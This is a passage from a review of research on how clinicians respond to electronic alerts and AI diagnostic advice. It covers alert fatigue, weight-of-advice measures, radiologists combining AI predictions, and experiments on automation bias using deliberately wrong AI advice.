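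The number of alerts a physician had seen recently mattered most. After adjustment, physicians who had seen fewer than 125 alerts in the previous 90 days, excluding drug alerts, responded in 39.3% of visits, and those who had seen more than 720 responded in 19.8% (odds ratio 0.38, 95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.42). Other alerts in the same visit had a smaller effect. Physicians responded in 35.2% of visits when there were none and 29.7% when there were three or more. The results were similar when the researchers compared each physician's responses only with that physician's own at other times, so differences between physicians probably do not explain them.

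Disagreement probably explains little of this decline. Physicians could answer the depression alert by recording that they had started treatment or referred the patient, or that the patient had refused or was already in treatment, so most of those who read it could have found a suitable answer. But Murad and colleagues did not adjust for the calendar date, so they cannot fully separate the effect of other alerts from the depression alert's own loss of novelty. Physicians could also treat depression without answering the alert.

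In *An experimental investigation of the impact of alert frequency and relevance*, Baysari, Zheng and colleagues (2020) asked 127 university students to enter 60 prescriptions in a hospital ordering system, which produced alerts on 10%, 50% or 80% of the orders, depending on the student's group. All the students then entered 20 more prescriptions and saw the same 10 alerts. The 10% group kept each of these alerts open for a median of 15.6 seconds, compared with 10.8 and 10.2 seconds in the other two groups.

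However, the faster students were just as accurate, with 86% to 91% of responses correct in all three groups. They may simply have become quicker with practice. The relevance of the earlier alerts also made no difference, which suggests that the students did not learn from false alarms. But nobody told them whether their responses were right, so they had little chance to learn how reliable the alerts were.

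### What clinicians say about alerts

*Understanding "Alert Fatigue" in Primary Care* (Gani, Litchfield and colleagues, 2025) combines nine studies of general practitioners' views, five of them from the United Kingdom. The review is about alert fatigue, but the doctors gave several reasons for not following alerts.

Some clinicians described fatigue. One doctor said that with boxes appearing all over the screen, "you don't see everything." Others described disagreeing with the alerts because they distrusted recommendations without evidence, had found interactions in textbooks that the software missed, or felt they could judge a familiar patient's health better than an algorithm.

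A third group of complaints, about lack of time and awkward software, fits neither description. One doctor with six or seven reminders to work through skipped the one about anticoagulation because it would take another five or ten minutes. The doctor had understood the advice and may well have agreed with it. Slow computers and drop-down lists that blocked access to the patient's notes also put doctors off.

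Many of the doctors valued alerts as a safety net in an increasingly complicated job, so they did not simply want fewer of them. Some thought that even an alert they closed at once made them briefly reconsider. Interviews can show that all these reactions exist, but not how common each one is.

The Australian junior doctors described three experiences that they or the researchers called fatigue: failing to notice an alert, recognizing it from its title or color and closing it without reading the rest, and having to work hard to understand it. Only the third consistently felt tiring. Doctors who closed alerts on sight often did not feel fatigued, so asking clinicians whether they are fatigued will miss some of those who have stopped reading alerts. Newton and colleagues recommend combining clinicians' own reports with data from the software.

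### Telling fatigue from disagreement

Clinicians with alert fatigue do not take in the advice, so they have not formed an opinion of it, whereas clinicians who disagree have taken it in and rejected it.

Suppose two physicians each treat a patient with a severe infection and weak kidneys. Both order the full dose of an antibiotic, and an alert recommends a lower one. The first physician reads the alert, decides that underdosing on the first day is the greater danger, and plans to check the patient's kidneys in the morning. The second has closed a dozen alerts that day and closes this one without reading it. Both choose "will monitor" from the list of reasons. The log shows two identical overrides, and reviewers who agree with the full dose would call both appropriate.

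The difference would matter for the next patient, who has equally weak kidneys but only a mild infection and should get the lower dose. The first physician would probably accept the alert this time, and the second would probably override it again. Other data could also help to tell the two apart:

| | Disagreement | Fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Time with the alert open | Long enough to read it, at least at first | Often too short to read it |
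| Same alert for different patients | Response depends on the patient | Response hardly changes |
| Important alerts over several months | Steady response unless opinions change | Response falls as alerts accumulate |
| After the hospital removes other alerts | Little change | Response recovers |

Viewing time is the easiest of these measures to collect. The Singapore physicians dismissed 72.5% of the urinary catheter alerts in under three seconds, and Wang and colleagues concluded that dismissal had become a self-reinforcing habit. But the alert appeared about eight times during one patient's stay, so a glance may have been enough to recognize it. Long viewing times are also ambiguous, because the physician may be confused by the alert or may have turned away to answer the phone.

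What a physician does after opening an alert can help show whether they took it in. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* tracked 616 alerts that primary care physicians had opened and found that the physicians went straight to the patient's record after 33.8% of them. A physician who opens the kidney results after a kidney alert has almost certainly taken in the alert, but one who does not may already know the results.

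Researchers could also ask clinicians to recall what an alert said, which would measure whether they took in the advice, whatever they thought of it. Ancker and colleagues cite a randomized trial of public health messages in which each additional message per week lowered recipients' odds of recalling the content by 41%.

Repeated alerts are harder to interpret because disagreement can turn into fatigue. One Australian doctor described reading an alert the first time and after that knowing only that it was irrelevant. A hospital clinician in *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026) often disagreed with the sepsis warning and could not remember ever catching a new case because of it. If she stops reading the warning, no harm is done as long as it is always wrong, but if she misses a correct one, her earlier disagreement has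 led to the kind of failure that defines fatigue.

Removing some alerts is a good test of alert fatigue only if researchers compare responses to the remaining alerts before and after. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. The rate could have fallen that much without any change in attention. If pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode, they will still override 43 of the remaining 50, which is 86%.

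The strongest evidence would come from choosing important alerts that experts agree clinicians should nearly always accept, and following that same set from the day it is introduced. The alerts for formerly blocked drug combinations in the study by Edrees and colleagues would suit this. But the hospital had not allowed overrides before, so there was no earlier rate to compare with, and the high override rate fits either explanation.

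## How much weight clinicians give to advice that contradicts them

Psychologists who study advice measure how far it moves people, which an override log does not show. A participant estimates some quantity, sees someone else's estimate of it, and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the advice that the participant moves:

weight of advice = (initial estimate − final estimate) / (initial estimate − advice)

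Suppose a general practitioner estimates a patient's risk of bowel cancer at 10%, a risk calculator estimates 30%, and she then revises her estimate to 20%. The weight she gave the calculator's advice is (10 − 20) / (10 − 30), or 0.5. It would be 0 if she had stayed at 10%, and 1 if she had adopted the calculator's 30%.

The measure is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, so researchers leave those cases out. They usually count a move past the advice as 1 and a move away from it as 0. When the advice is only two points from the first estimate, moving one point toward it gives a weight of 0.5. An average of 0.5 can mean that everyone moved halfway to the advice, or that half the people ignored it and the other half copied it.

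### Advice discounting

How much weight advice deserves depends on how accurate it is. If neither the clinician nor the advisor tends to guess too high or too low, and their errors are independent, the final estimate is most accurate on average when

best weight = *C*² / (*C*² + *A*²)

where *C* is the typical size of the clinician's errors and *A* the typical size of the advisor's. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5. If the clinician is typically off by 20 points and a calculator by 10, it is 400 / 500, or 0.8. Advice discounting means giving advice less weight than it deserves by this standard. Psychologists often treat any weight below 0.5 as discounting, which makes sense for advice from a peer but is too lenient when the advisor is much better than the person receiving the advice.

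Most people give advice a weight well below 0.5, the point at which it would count as much as their own judgment. Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, trace the measure to a 1997 experiment in which people estimated the number of infected cattle in Britain from a map. The average weight was mostly between 0.2 and 0.3, and later experiments with general knowledge and forecasting gave similar results. People often give more weight to advice from an algorithm, 0.35 to 0.45 in one series of experiments, but national security professionals gave it only 0.15 to 0.30. In another experiment, students without medical training chose drug doses for simulated intensive care patients. They gave the algorithm's advice a weight of about 0.25, although the researchers had told them it was good and they could watch the patients' vital signs respond.

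One proposed cause of underweighting advice is anchoring, in which people start from their first estimate and adjust it too little. Another is that people know the reasons for their own opinion but not the reasons for the advice, so their own opinion seems better supported. If so, explaining the advice should increase its weight. Overconfidence may also contribute, since people who overrate their own accuracy will see little need for help. People still give more weight to better advisors. When researchers randomly paired participants with good or poor advisors in a general knowledge task, participants gave the good advisors' advice an average weight of 0.52 and the poor advisors' advice 0.26.

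### Estimates of risk and survival

Pálfi and colleagues tested whether doctors discount advice about patients in the same way. They used QCancer, a calculator available in the record software of British general practices, which estimates the chance of cancer from a patient's symptoms and risk factors. Each of 157 general practitioners assessed 20 invented patients with possible symptoms of bowel cancer. The doctors estimated the risk, saw QCancer's figure and then entered a final estimate. They had to retype their first answer to keep it, so that nobody would keep it just to save effort.

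On average, the doctors' first estimates differed from QCancer's by 16.5 percentage points, and the doctors then moved 10.2 points toward QCancer's figure. The mean weight of advice was 0.54, one of the highest in the literature. But doctors seldom moved about halfway. They kept their first estimate in 29.0% of responses and adopted QCancer's figure in 27.2%, and only 12% of the weights were between 0.4 and 0.6.

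Pálfi and colleagues found that doctors changed their estimates most when the advice was furthest from their own figure, although they gave distant advice somewhat less weight. On the fitted curve, an extra point of disagreement adds about 0.78 points of change when the disagreement is tiny and about 0.58 when it is 50 points. In an earlier study of 15 general practitioners, the experienced ones said that they ignored a cancer calculator when it conflicted with their judgment. If doctors behaved this way, the changes would grow with the disagreement up to a point and then shrink, but Pálfi and colleagues found no such reversal.

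Half of the doctors had read how QCancer was developed and that it distinguished patients with cancer from those without it about 90% of the time. This made no detectable difference to how far they revised their judgments in response to its advice, which counts against the idea that people discount advice because they don't know how it was produced. But most of the doctors already thought well of such calculators, so the information may have added little to what they believed.

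A weight of 0.54 was probably too low. The case descriptions contained only facts that QCancer uses, so the doctors had no relevant information that the calculator lacked. Pálfi and colleagues think that the best weight was close to 1. It would be lower in a real consultation, where the doctor can see how ill the patient looks and may remember how he looked last year. The participants may have been unusually receptive, since they had volunteered for a study that they knew was about algorithms. On the other hand, writing down a first estimate, which general practitioners don't normally do, may have anchored them.

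Clinicians in palliative care gave advice less weight than their own judgment, even when they believed it came from an algorithm. *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death* (Bruun, White and colleagues, 2022) asked 283 doctors, nurses and other staff to estimate the chance that each of five patients with advanced cancer would survive two weeks. All of them then received the same advice from a prognostic tool called PiPS-B14. The researchers told half of the participants its true source, and told the other half that it came from a clinician of a different profession (a nurse if the participant was a doctor, and a doctor otherwise).

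Participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.44 when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm and 0.31 when it was labelled as coming from a clinician. The gap was 0.13 both for doctors, who thought the clinician was a nurse, and for nurses, who thought the clinician was a doctor, so professional rank does not seem to explain it. The researchers had described the algorithm as about as accurate as a doctor or nurse, which would justify a weight of about 0.5. By that standard, participants discounted its advice only slightly. The right weight for the supposed colleague's advice is less clear, because participants knew nothing about that person's record.

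The weight also varied with the estimate given as advice. It was 0.40 for an estimate of 50%, 0.31 for 75% and 0.43 for 90%. There were only five patients, so these differences may be due more to the particular cases than to the estimates.

### Yes-or-no diagnoses

When a decision has only two options, such as whether to remove a mole, researchers count how often clinicians switch to the system's answer when it differs from their own. This count misses changes in confidence, since a dermatologist may become much less sure of her decision without changing it.

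Dreiseitl and Binder (2005), in *Do physicians value decision support?*, showed 52 dermatologists 25 images of skin lesions each. For each lesion, the dermatologists recommended removing it or leaving it, then saw a decision support system's recommendation and could revise their own. When the two recommendations differed, the dermatologists changed theirs 24% of the time.

Dreiseitl and Binder concluded that physicians are quite susceptible to advice that contradicts them, and that developers must therefore validate their systems carefully. Physicians followed the advice in 24% of disagreements, so one could equally call them resistant. As with override rates, the better description depends on how often the advice was right, which the 24% does not show.

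Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, separated good advice from bad. Twelve dermatologists at German university hospitals, all co-authors of the paper, each judged 100 images, half showing melanomas and half harmless moles. They later saw the same images with their first answer, an AI system's diagnosis and the system's confidence as a percentage. Their accuracy rose from 65.0% to 73.6%, while the system alone reached 81.9%.

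The dermatologists and the system disagreed on 37% of the images, and the system was right in nearly three quarters of those disagreements. The dermatologists switched in 46% of the cases where the system was right and in 39% of the cases where it was wrong. The study had so few participants that the confidence intervals overlap widely (33% to 58% and 23% to 56%), so it is unclear whether the dermatologists could tell good advice from bad. In the later German melanoma study, 109 physicians switched in 55% of the cases where the system was right and in 44% of the cases where it was wrong.

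The dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' study improved mainly because the system was right more often than they were, rather than because they were skilled at choosing when to follow it. They yielded in 43% of disagreements, and their accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points. If they had yielded in the same share of disagreements at random, it would still have risen by about 7 points.

### How radiologists combine AI predictions with their own reading

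To show that clinicians misjudge advice, researchers need to know what a clinician should have believed after seeing it. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) worked this out for chest X-rays in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 radiologists read images from 324 past patients and estimate the probability of each possible finding. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, and sometimes they saw predictions from CheXpert, an AI system that uses only the image. Because many chest conditions have no definitive test, the researchers counted a reading as accurate if it matched the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

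CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions, but their average accuracy did not improve.

To find out why, the researchers used the 68 radiologists who had read the same images with and without the AI predictions. Their method works with odds. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. By Bayes' rule, new evidence multiplies the odds by a factor called the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely that evidence is when the condition is present than when it is absent. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

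log(odds with AI) = *b* × log(likelihood ratio of the AI prediction) + *d* × log(odds without AI)

Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists gave an AI prediction much less weight than their own information. They estimated the weights at 0.26 for the AI prediction and 0.88 for the radiologists' own information. Someone who combines the evidence perfectly would give each a weight of 1.

Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a finding at 20%, and the AI prediction should multiply her odds by 6. The odds should rise from 0.25 to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. With the estimated weights they rise only to about 0.47, or 32%. (The 0.26 is not a weight of advice in the earlier sense, because it applies to the strength of the evidence and not to the distance between two estimates.)

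The likelihood ratio is hard to calculate because the radiologist and CheXpert look at the same image. If she has already noticed the shadow that raised CheXpert's prediction, she learns less from the prediction than someone who had not seen the X-ray would. The researchers therefore calculated the ratio in different ways. The simplest ignores the radiologist's own opinion. For the others, they trained a statistical model to predict the expert panel's verdict from the AI's predictions and the radiologist's unaided estimates. This measures how much the AI's predictions add to what the radiologist already believes. They then checked which version best matched what the radiologists reported after seeing the AI's predictions.

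The version that ignores the overlap fitted far better, meaning that the radiologists treated the AI prediction as if it were independent of what they had already seen.

A radiologist can revise her estimate in the wrong direction if she treats an AI prediction as independent of what she has already seen in the image. For example, a radiologist might see a worrying shadow and estimate a 60% chance of a finding that 10% of patients have. CheXpert usually predicts about 70% for images with such a shadow, but this time it predicts 30%. That is high for patients in general but low for this kind of image, so it should reassure her. If she treats it as independent evidence, she will become more worried instead. In 22.5% of the readings, the correct calculation and the one that assumes independence moved the estimate in opposite directions, and in those readings the AI made the radiologists less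 accurate.

The radiologists did better when CheXpert, the AI, was confident that a finding was absent, but worse when its prediction was in the uncertain middle range. These gains and losses roughly cancelled out. Giving the AI too little weight could not have caused this harm by itself, because a radiologist who moves in the right direction but not far enough still ends up closer to the best estimate than where she started. The radiologists lowered their estimates when CheXpert was confident that nothing was wrong, which does not fit another explanation the researchers considered, that fear of being sued might make radiologists willing to raise their estimates but not to lower them.

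The results don't show whether the radiologists reasoned badly or misunderstood how CheXpert works. They had seen its output for 50 example patients before they started, and only 16% considered it inaccurate, so general distrust probably doesn't explain the results. The researchers did not preregister this part of the analysis, and newer systems might produce different results.

### Advice in daily practice

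Participants in an experiment have to look at the advice before giving a final answer, whereas clinicians at work may consult it only after they have decided, or not at all.

In *Feasibility and impact of a computerised clinical decision support system*, Johnson, Evans and colleagues (2015) studied a program that recommended tests and drugs for patients with new chest pain at English hospital clinics. Clinicians used it for 86% of eligible patients, but in two thirds of the 40 consultations that the researchers observed at one hospital, they opened it only after they had told the patient their decision and the patient had left. The clinicians disagreed with the recommended tests in almost half of the 40 consultations, and they kept their original plan every time.

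Their reasons were partly medical. The program left out family history and the treadmill test, both of which the clinicians relied on, although the national guideline behind the program had advised against the treadmill test. They also had to classify the pain as typical, atypical or not heart-related. Some chose "atypical" for pain they were sure did not come from the heart, then disagreed when the program recommended more tests. Others chose their answers so that the result would match their own judgment. Some recommended tests were unavailable or had long waiting lists. But the clinicians also broadly agreed that technology should not drive clinical decisions, and that the program was useful mainly for reassurance.

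After clinicians got the program, 75% of patients had tests that matched its recommendation. Johnson and colleagues also worked out what the program would have recommended for earlier patients, and 74% of them had matching tests. Clinicians had therefore agreed with the program about as often before they had it, so the 75% does not show that they accepted its advice. Their refusal to change their minds means that the program could not have corrected any mistakes about tests in the consultations that the researchers watched, though it does not prove that the clinicians decided badly, because nobody judged whether they were right when they disagreed with the program.

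*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) reports much more agreement. It covers 117,063 scans for suspected blood clots in the lungs at an American health system between 2012 and 2024. About 62,900 of the scans date from after the health system began introducing an AI image reader in 2019. Radiologists diagnosed a clot in 84% of the scans the AI flagged and agreed with the AI on 97% of the scans where it found none.

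The researchers infer that radiologists accept negative AI results more readily than positive ones, but the difference may only reflect how rare clots are. The AI alone found a clot in 1.7% of scans, and the radiologist alone found one in 1.6%, so the two kinds of disagreement were about equally common. Because the AI flagged only about 11% of scans, disagreements made up a much larger share of the flagged scans than of the rest.

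Clinicians may also agree with an alert that did not influence them. For the typical radiologist, 99.7% of the alerts arrived after she had opened the scan, so she may often have seen the clot before the flag. Radiologists diagnosed clots in 10.1% of scans before they had the AI and in 10.3% afterward, which suggests that the AI changed few diagnoses or that the changes balanced out.

Radiologists rejected about 30% of the AI's positive flags in the first year and about 12% by the second, after which the rate roughly leveled off. They may have learned from later results that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them as carefully (automation bias). The software's display also improved over the period and more hospitals joined, which may also have contributed to the drop.

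To tell learning from automation bias, researchers would need to know how many of the rejected flags were correct. Repeat scans provide limited evidence. When patients had another scan within 30 days of a rejected flag, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 65% of cases and that there was one in 31%. Some of those clots may have been new, and patients who return for a second scan are not typical. Still, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues offer no evidence that the early rejections were mostly mistakes, so the fall from 30% to 12% is not clearly an improvement.

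### Confidence, experience and unfamiliar cases

Clinicians are less likely to change their judgment when they are confident in it. The dermatologists in Dreiseitl and Binder's study were less likely to follow the system when they were confident in their first diagnosis. Pálfi and colleagues asked doctors for the narrowest range that almost certainly contained their estimate, and those who gave narrower ranges changed their estimates by fewer points. That result may be partly arithmetic, because doctors who give low estimates tend to have both narrow ranges and less room to change their estimates.

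Resisting advice when confident is reasonable if confidence is a good guide to accuracy, but it was a poor guide for the dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' study. In the disagreements, their average confidence before seeing the advice was 63% when they were right and 61% when they were wrong. The system's confidence was much more informative, at 65% when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. The dermatologists made some use of this, as the system's average confidence was 63% in the disagreements where they switched and 54% where they did not. They would probably have done better with a stricter rule of yielding only when the system was confident.

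Agarwal and colleagues found that AI predictions helped when radiologists were unsure and did harm when they were confident that a finding was absent. This suggests that confident radiologists should have changed their estimates less in response to the AI. But estimates vary between readings of the same image, and an extreme first estimate tends to be followed by a less extreme one even without advice. This could account for some of the apparent harm.

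Experience had only a modest effect in these studies. Dreiseitl and Binder found that experienced dermatologists were only slightly less likely to change their minds. In the palliative care trial, staff with up to five years in the field gave advice a weight of 0.43, compared with about 0.35 for those with more, but total years of clinical work made almost no difference. Among the radiologists reading lung scans, agreement with positive flags was not clearly related to years since medical school. Individual radiologists still differed widely, with some rejecting half of the flags and others almost none.

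Clinicians' familiarity with a problem may matter more than their years of experience. In *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations*, a Google study, Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues (2026) asked nine primary care physicians to write plans for 200 invented patients, with one physician per patient. The physicians then read a recommendation from a Gemini language model and could revise their plans. They left the plan unchanged in 22.1% of ordinary primary care cases, 13.5% of emergency and hospital cases and 7.5% of specialist cases. The share of plans that followed the reference guidelines rose from 50.5% to 70.0% overall, and from 30.2% to 60.4% in the specialist cases.

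These physicians look far more receptive than the chest-pain clinicians, partly because most of their revisions added a test, a possible diagnosis, a treatment or a referral that the first plan had left out. This is often easier than giving up an opinion, since a physician who adds a forgotten blood test after a reminder does not have to admit that her plan was wrong. The study also includes some real disagreements, such as one in which the model recommended a thyroid drug before tests had confirmed the diagnosis and the physician refused.

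The size of the improvement is also uncertain. Another Gemini model graded the plans, rating 25.5% as improved and 3.0% as worse, but its criteria may favor the long, complete answers that language models tend to write. No comparison group revised its plans without the AI, so some of the gain may have come from reviewing the plans a second time. Bergamaschi and colleagues acknowledge both problems.

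### Whether clinicians discount too much

In experiments where the advice was better than the clinicians' own judgment, they mostly gave it too little weight. The dermatologists in Maron and colleagues' study would have been right 82% of the time if they had copied the system, but they gained only about half of the improvement that copying would have brought. The doctors in Pálfi and colleagues' study moved their judgments a little over halfway toward the result of a calculator that they had no good reason to contradict. Even so, they gave the advice much more weight than one would expect from older psychological experiments.

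These experiments probably exaggerate how much weight advice deserves in clinical practice, because they withhold most of the information that a clinician would have and a system would not. When Agarwal and colleagues gave radiologists the patient's clinical history, which CheXpert lacked, the radiologists' average error fell by 4%. This benefit was modest, but larger than the benefit from the AI predictions. The systems in these experiments were also at least as accurate as the typical participant. Clinicians are right to discount advice from a poor system, and the hospital prescribers who dismissed irrelevant drug alerts were usually right to do so.

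Persuading clinicians to give all advice more weight would therefore be a crude remedy. It would have helped the dermatologists, but it would also have led them to accept more of the system's wrong diagnoses. Other researchers study this error by giving clinicians deliberately wrong advice. More weight could also have increased the radiologists' errors in the readings where they moved in the wrong direction, since they would have moved further.

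Agarwal and colleagues calculated which cases would be best left to the AI alone, to the radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. Given how the radiologists behaved, the best arrangement seldom combined the two. Most cases with confident AI predictions went to the AI, and most uncertain ones went to radiologists, usually without the prediction. If the radiologists had weighed the predictions correctly, it would have been best to show them the predictions in many more cases.

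## When clinicians follow advice that is wrong

When researchers deliberately give clinicians wrong advice, many follow it, including some who would have been right on their own. In the previous section's experiments, by contrast, clinicians mostly gave good advice too little weight.

### Automation bias and reasonable trust

A clinician can reasonably follow wrong advice if the system is more accurate than she is and nothing in the case reveals the error. If she always follows such a system, she will repeat its errors but still do better than she would alone. Following wrong advice is automation bias only when her own information should have shown her that the advice was wrong. For example, the system's past accuracy does not justify giving penicillin when the record in front of her lists a severe penicillin allergy.

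As systems improve, it becomes reasonable to trust them in more cases. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care* (2026), comparative studies have found that language models outperform physicians in diagnosis, choice of tests and treatment recommendations. A physician who usually deferred to such a model would often be acting sensibly.

*The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause: acting on wrong advice (commission) and failing to act because the system gave no prompt (omission). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision support made an incorrect judgment 26% more likely. The meta-analysis drew on only a few studies, of tasks such as reading electrocardiograms.

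To demonstrate automation bias, an experiment needs wrong advice, evidence in the case that contradicts that advice, and a measure of how clinicians perform without advice. Many experiments lack that measure.

### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-rays, each with a short case history and a suggested diagnosis. The suggestion was wrong in two of the eight cases. Human experts had produced all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and the rest that it came from an experienced radiologist.

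Radiologists did 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians did 38% better. The supposed source of the advice did not detectably affect their accuracy. Radiologists rated the advice lower when they thought an AI had produced it, yet they relied on it just as much. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study of mostly nurses, found a similar gap between opinion and behavior. Participants trusted wrong recommendations less on average but still accepted half of them.

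Gaube and colleagues describe 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians as susceptible, because they gave the wrong diagnosis every time the advice was wrong. But each physician had only two such cases, so chance could produce a group like this. If every radiologist had an even chance of rejecting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would fail both times and a quarter would succeed both times, and the actual figures were both 28%. None of the personal characteristics the researchers measured predicted who was susceptible, which also fits chance. The experiment had no cases without advice, so it cannot show how many of the errors the physicians would have made without it.

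Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, measured clinicians' accuracy with and without AI. They gave 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states each patient's symptoms, examination, laboratory results and chest X-ray, and asked whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) had caused the patient's breathing to fail. In two cases without AI, 73.0% of their answers were right. Accuracy was 2.9 percentage points higher than without AI in three cases with predictions from a standard AI model, and 11.3 points lower than without AI (95% confidence interval 7.2 to 15.5) in three cases with predictions from a deliberately biased model.

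Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or older. Clinicians who saw its predictions also had the laboratory results and the X-ray, so many probably had the information to reject them. The loss from the biased models was about four times the gain from the standard one. If a fifth of a hospital's predictions came from models as bad as these, the gain and the loss would roughly cancel out.

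Training in AI doesn't seem to fully protect physicians from following wrong advice. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its answers. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the physicians, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. These physicians scored an average of 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

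*When you work with intelligent machines* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of the cases, a woman with drooping eyelids, trouble swallowing and antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a disease that weakens the muscles. The altered advice suggested ALS instead and cited an electrical test of the muscles that was not in the case description. A physician could have caught the error by checking the case description for the test.

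Consulting ChatGPT was optional, and only about 70% of participants did so, according to NEJM Clinician. The effect on physicians who read the flawed advice may therefore have been larger than the average effect. Every participant had taken the course, so the trial could not test whether it helped. Physicians offered flawed recommendations did worse than those offered accurate ones, but no group worked without AI, so it is unclear whether flawed recommendations were worse than none.

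### Cancers that the AI did not mark

Errors of omission are a particular concern in breast screening, where an image reader marks suspicious areas and leaves the rest of the mammogram unmarked. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had 10 readers from the English screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, examine 60 sets of mammograms without AI and again with it at least six weeks later. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. Readers found a median of 71% of these 14 cancers without the AI and 39% with it.

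Eye-tracking cameras recorded fewer fixations per second in these cases when readers had the AI (0.44 compared with 0.47), which suggests that they searched less thoroughly. The difference is small, however, and some of the readers' lowered suspicion may have been reasonable, because a missing mark is evidence against cancer if the AI finds most cancers.

The AI's false alarms did not mislead the readers in the same way. Among 14 women without cancer whose mammograms the AI had wrongly marked, the readers correctly cleared 39% with the AI and 21% without it. The AI gave each mark a suspicion score from 0 to 100 and displayed scores as low as 10, so readers may have found a low score reassuring. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* gives an example in which six of the 10 readers wrongly marked a normal mammogram when they read it alone. Two did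 so with the AI, whose three marks scored 35 or less.

The researchers chose the 60 cases so that the AI would be wrong in 28 of them. The results therefore do not show how many cancers screening programs would miss. The readers also had limited experience with AI, as Hall (2026) notes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. With more practice, they might learn where the AI tends to fail, or they might come to rely on it more.

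### Learning from outcomes

Physicians in these experiments did not find out whether the advice had been right. At work they sometimes do, and they might then learn to distrust a bad system. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this with a fictitious disease and an experimental drug. Each physician saw 60 patients. An AI had classified half of them as highly sensitive to the drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

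The classification did not predict how well the drug worked. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of treated patients and 20% of untreated ones recovered in both groups. The physicians treated 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. On average, each physician withheld the drug from about ten more patients in the second group than in the first, so about five fewer of each physician's patients recovered. The physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. Their average ratings were 69.5 for the "highly sensitive" group and 51 for the other, but the correct answer was 50 for both.

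In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect, and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The physicians gave it to 78% of the supposedly sensitive patients and 37% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second, although the correct rating for both was 0.

Part of the problem was that the physicians' choices skewed the evidence they saw. In the second experiment, the average physician left only six or seven of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few for a good comparison. But the same physician left about 19 of the other group untreated, and about 13 of them recovered, which should have raised doubts about the drug.

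The physicians may not have been deferring to AI in particular. Their opinion of the AI's reliability had no detectable effect on how they treated patients. In an earlier version of the task, members of the public made the same mistake when the researchers did not present the classification as an AI's, so people may respond this way to any official-looking label. The physicians also had no reason to suspect that the system was unvalidated. With real patients, clinicians have far more information than a label and an outcome.

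### How physicians reason about a contradiction

*Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments in which physicians thought aloud as they decided whether patients had COPD. The main experiment had 47 novices, all medical students or physicians in their first year of practice. Each diagnosed one patient from a lung scan alone and two from a scan, a table of lung measurements and AI advice, which was correct for one patient and wrong for the other. The scan and the measurements always pointed to the right diagnosis, so novices who followed the wrong advice went against the evidence on the screen.

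The novices were right in 77% of cases without advice, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice, 36 had first reached the correct diagnosis, but only 24 gave it as their final answer. So at least 12 of the 36 gave up a correct diagnosis, which closely fits the definition of automation bias.

The recordings show several ways of dealing with a contradiction:

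| Reaction | What the physician does | When it leads to an error |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the AI | Keeps the first diagnosis without another look | The AI is right |
| Favoring the AI | Adopts its diagnosis because it is probably more accurate | The AI is wrong |
| Justifying oneself | Rechecks only the findings behind the first diagnosis | The AI is right |
| Supporting the AI | Looks for a reading of the evidence that fits the advice | The AI is wrong |
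| Explaining the AI away | Looks for a reason why it might have failed | The AI is right |
| Considering both | Rechecks the evidence for each diagnosis | The evidence is misleading |

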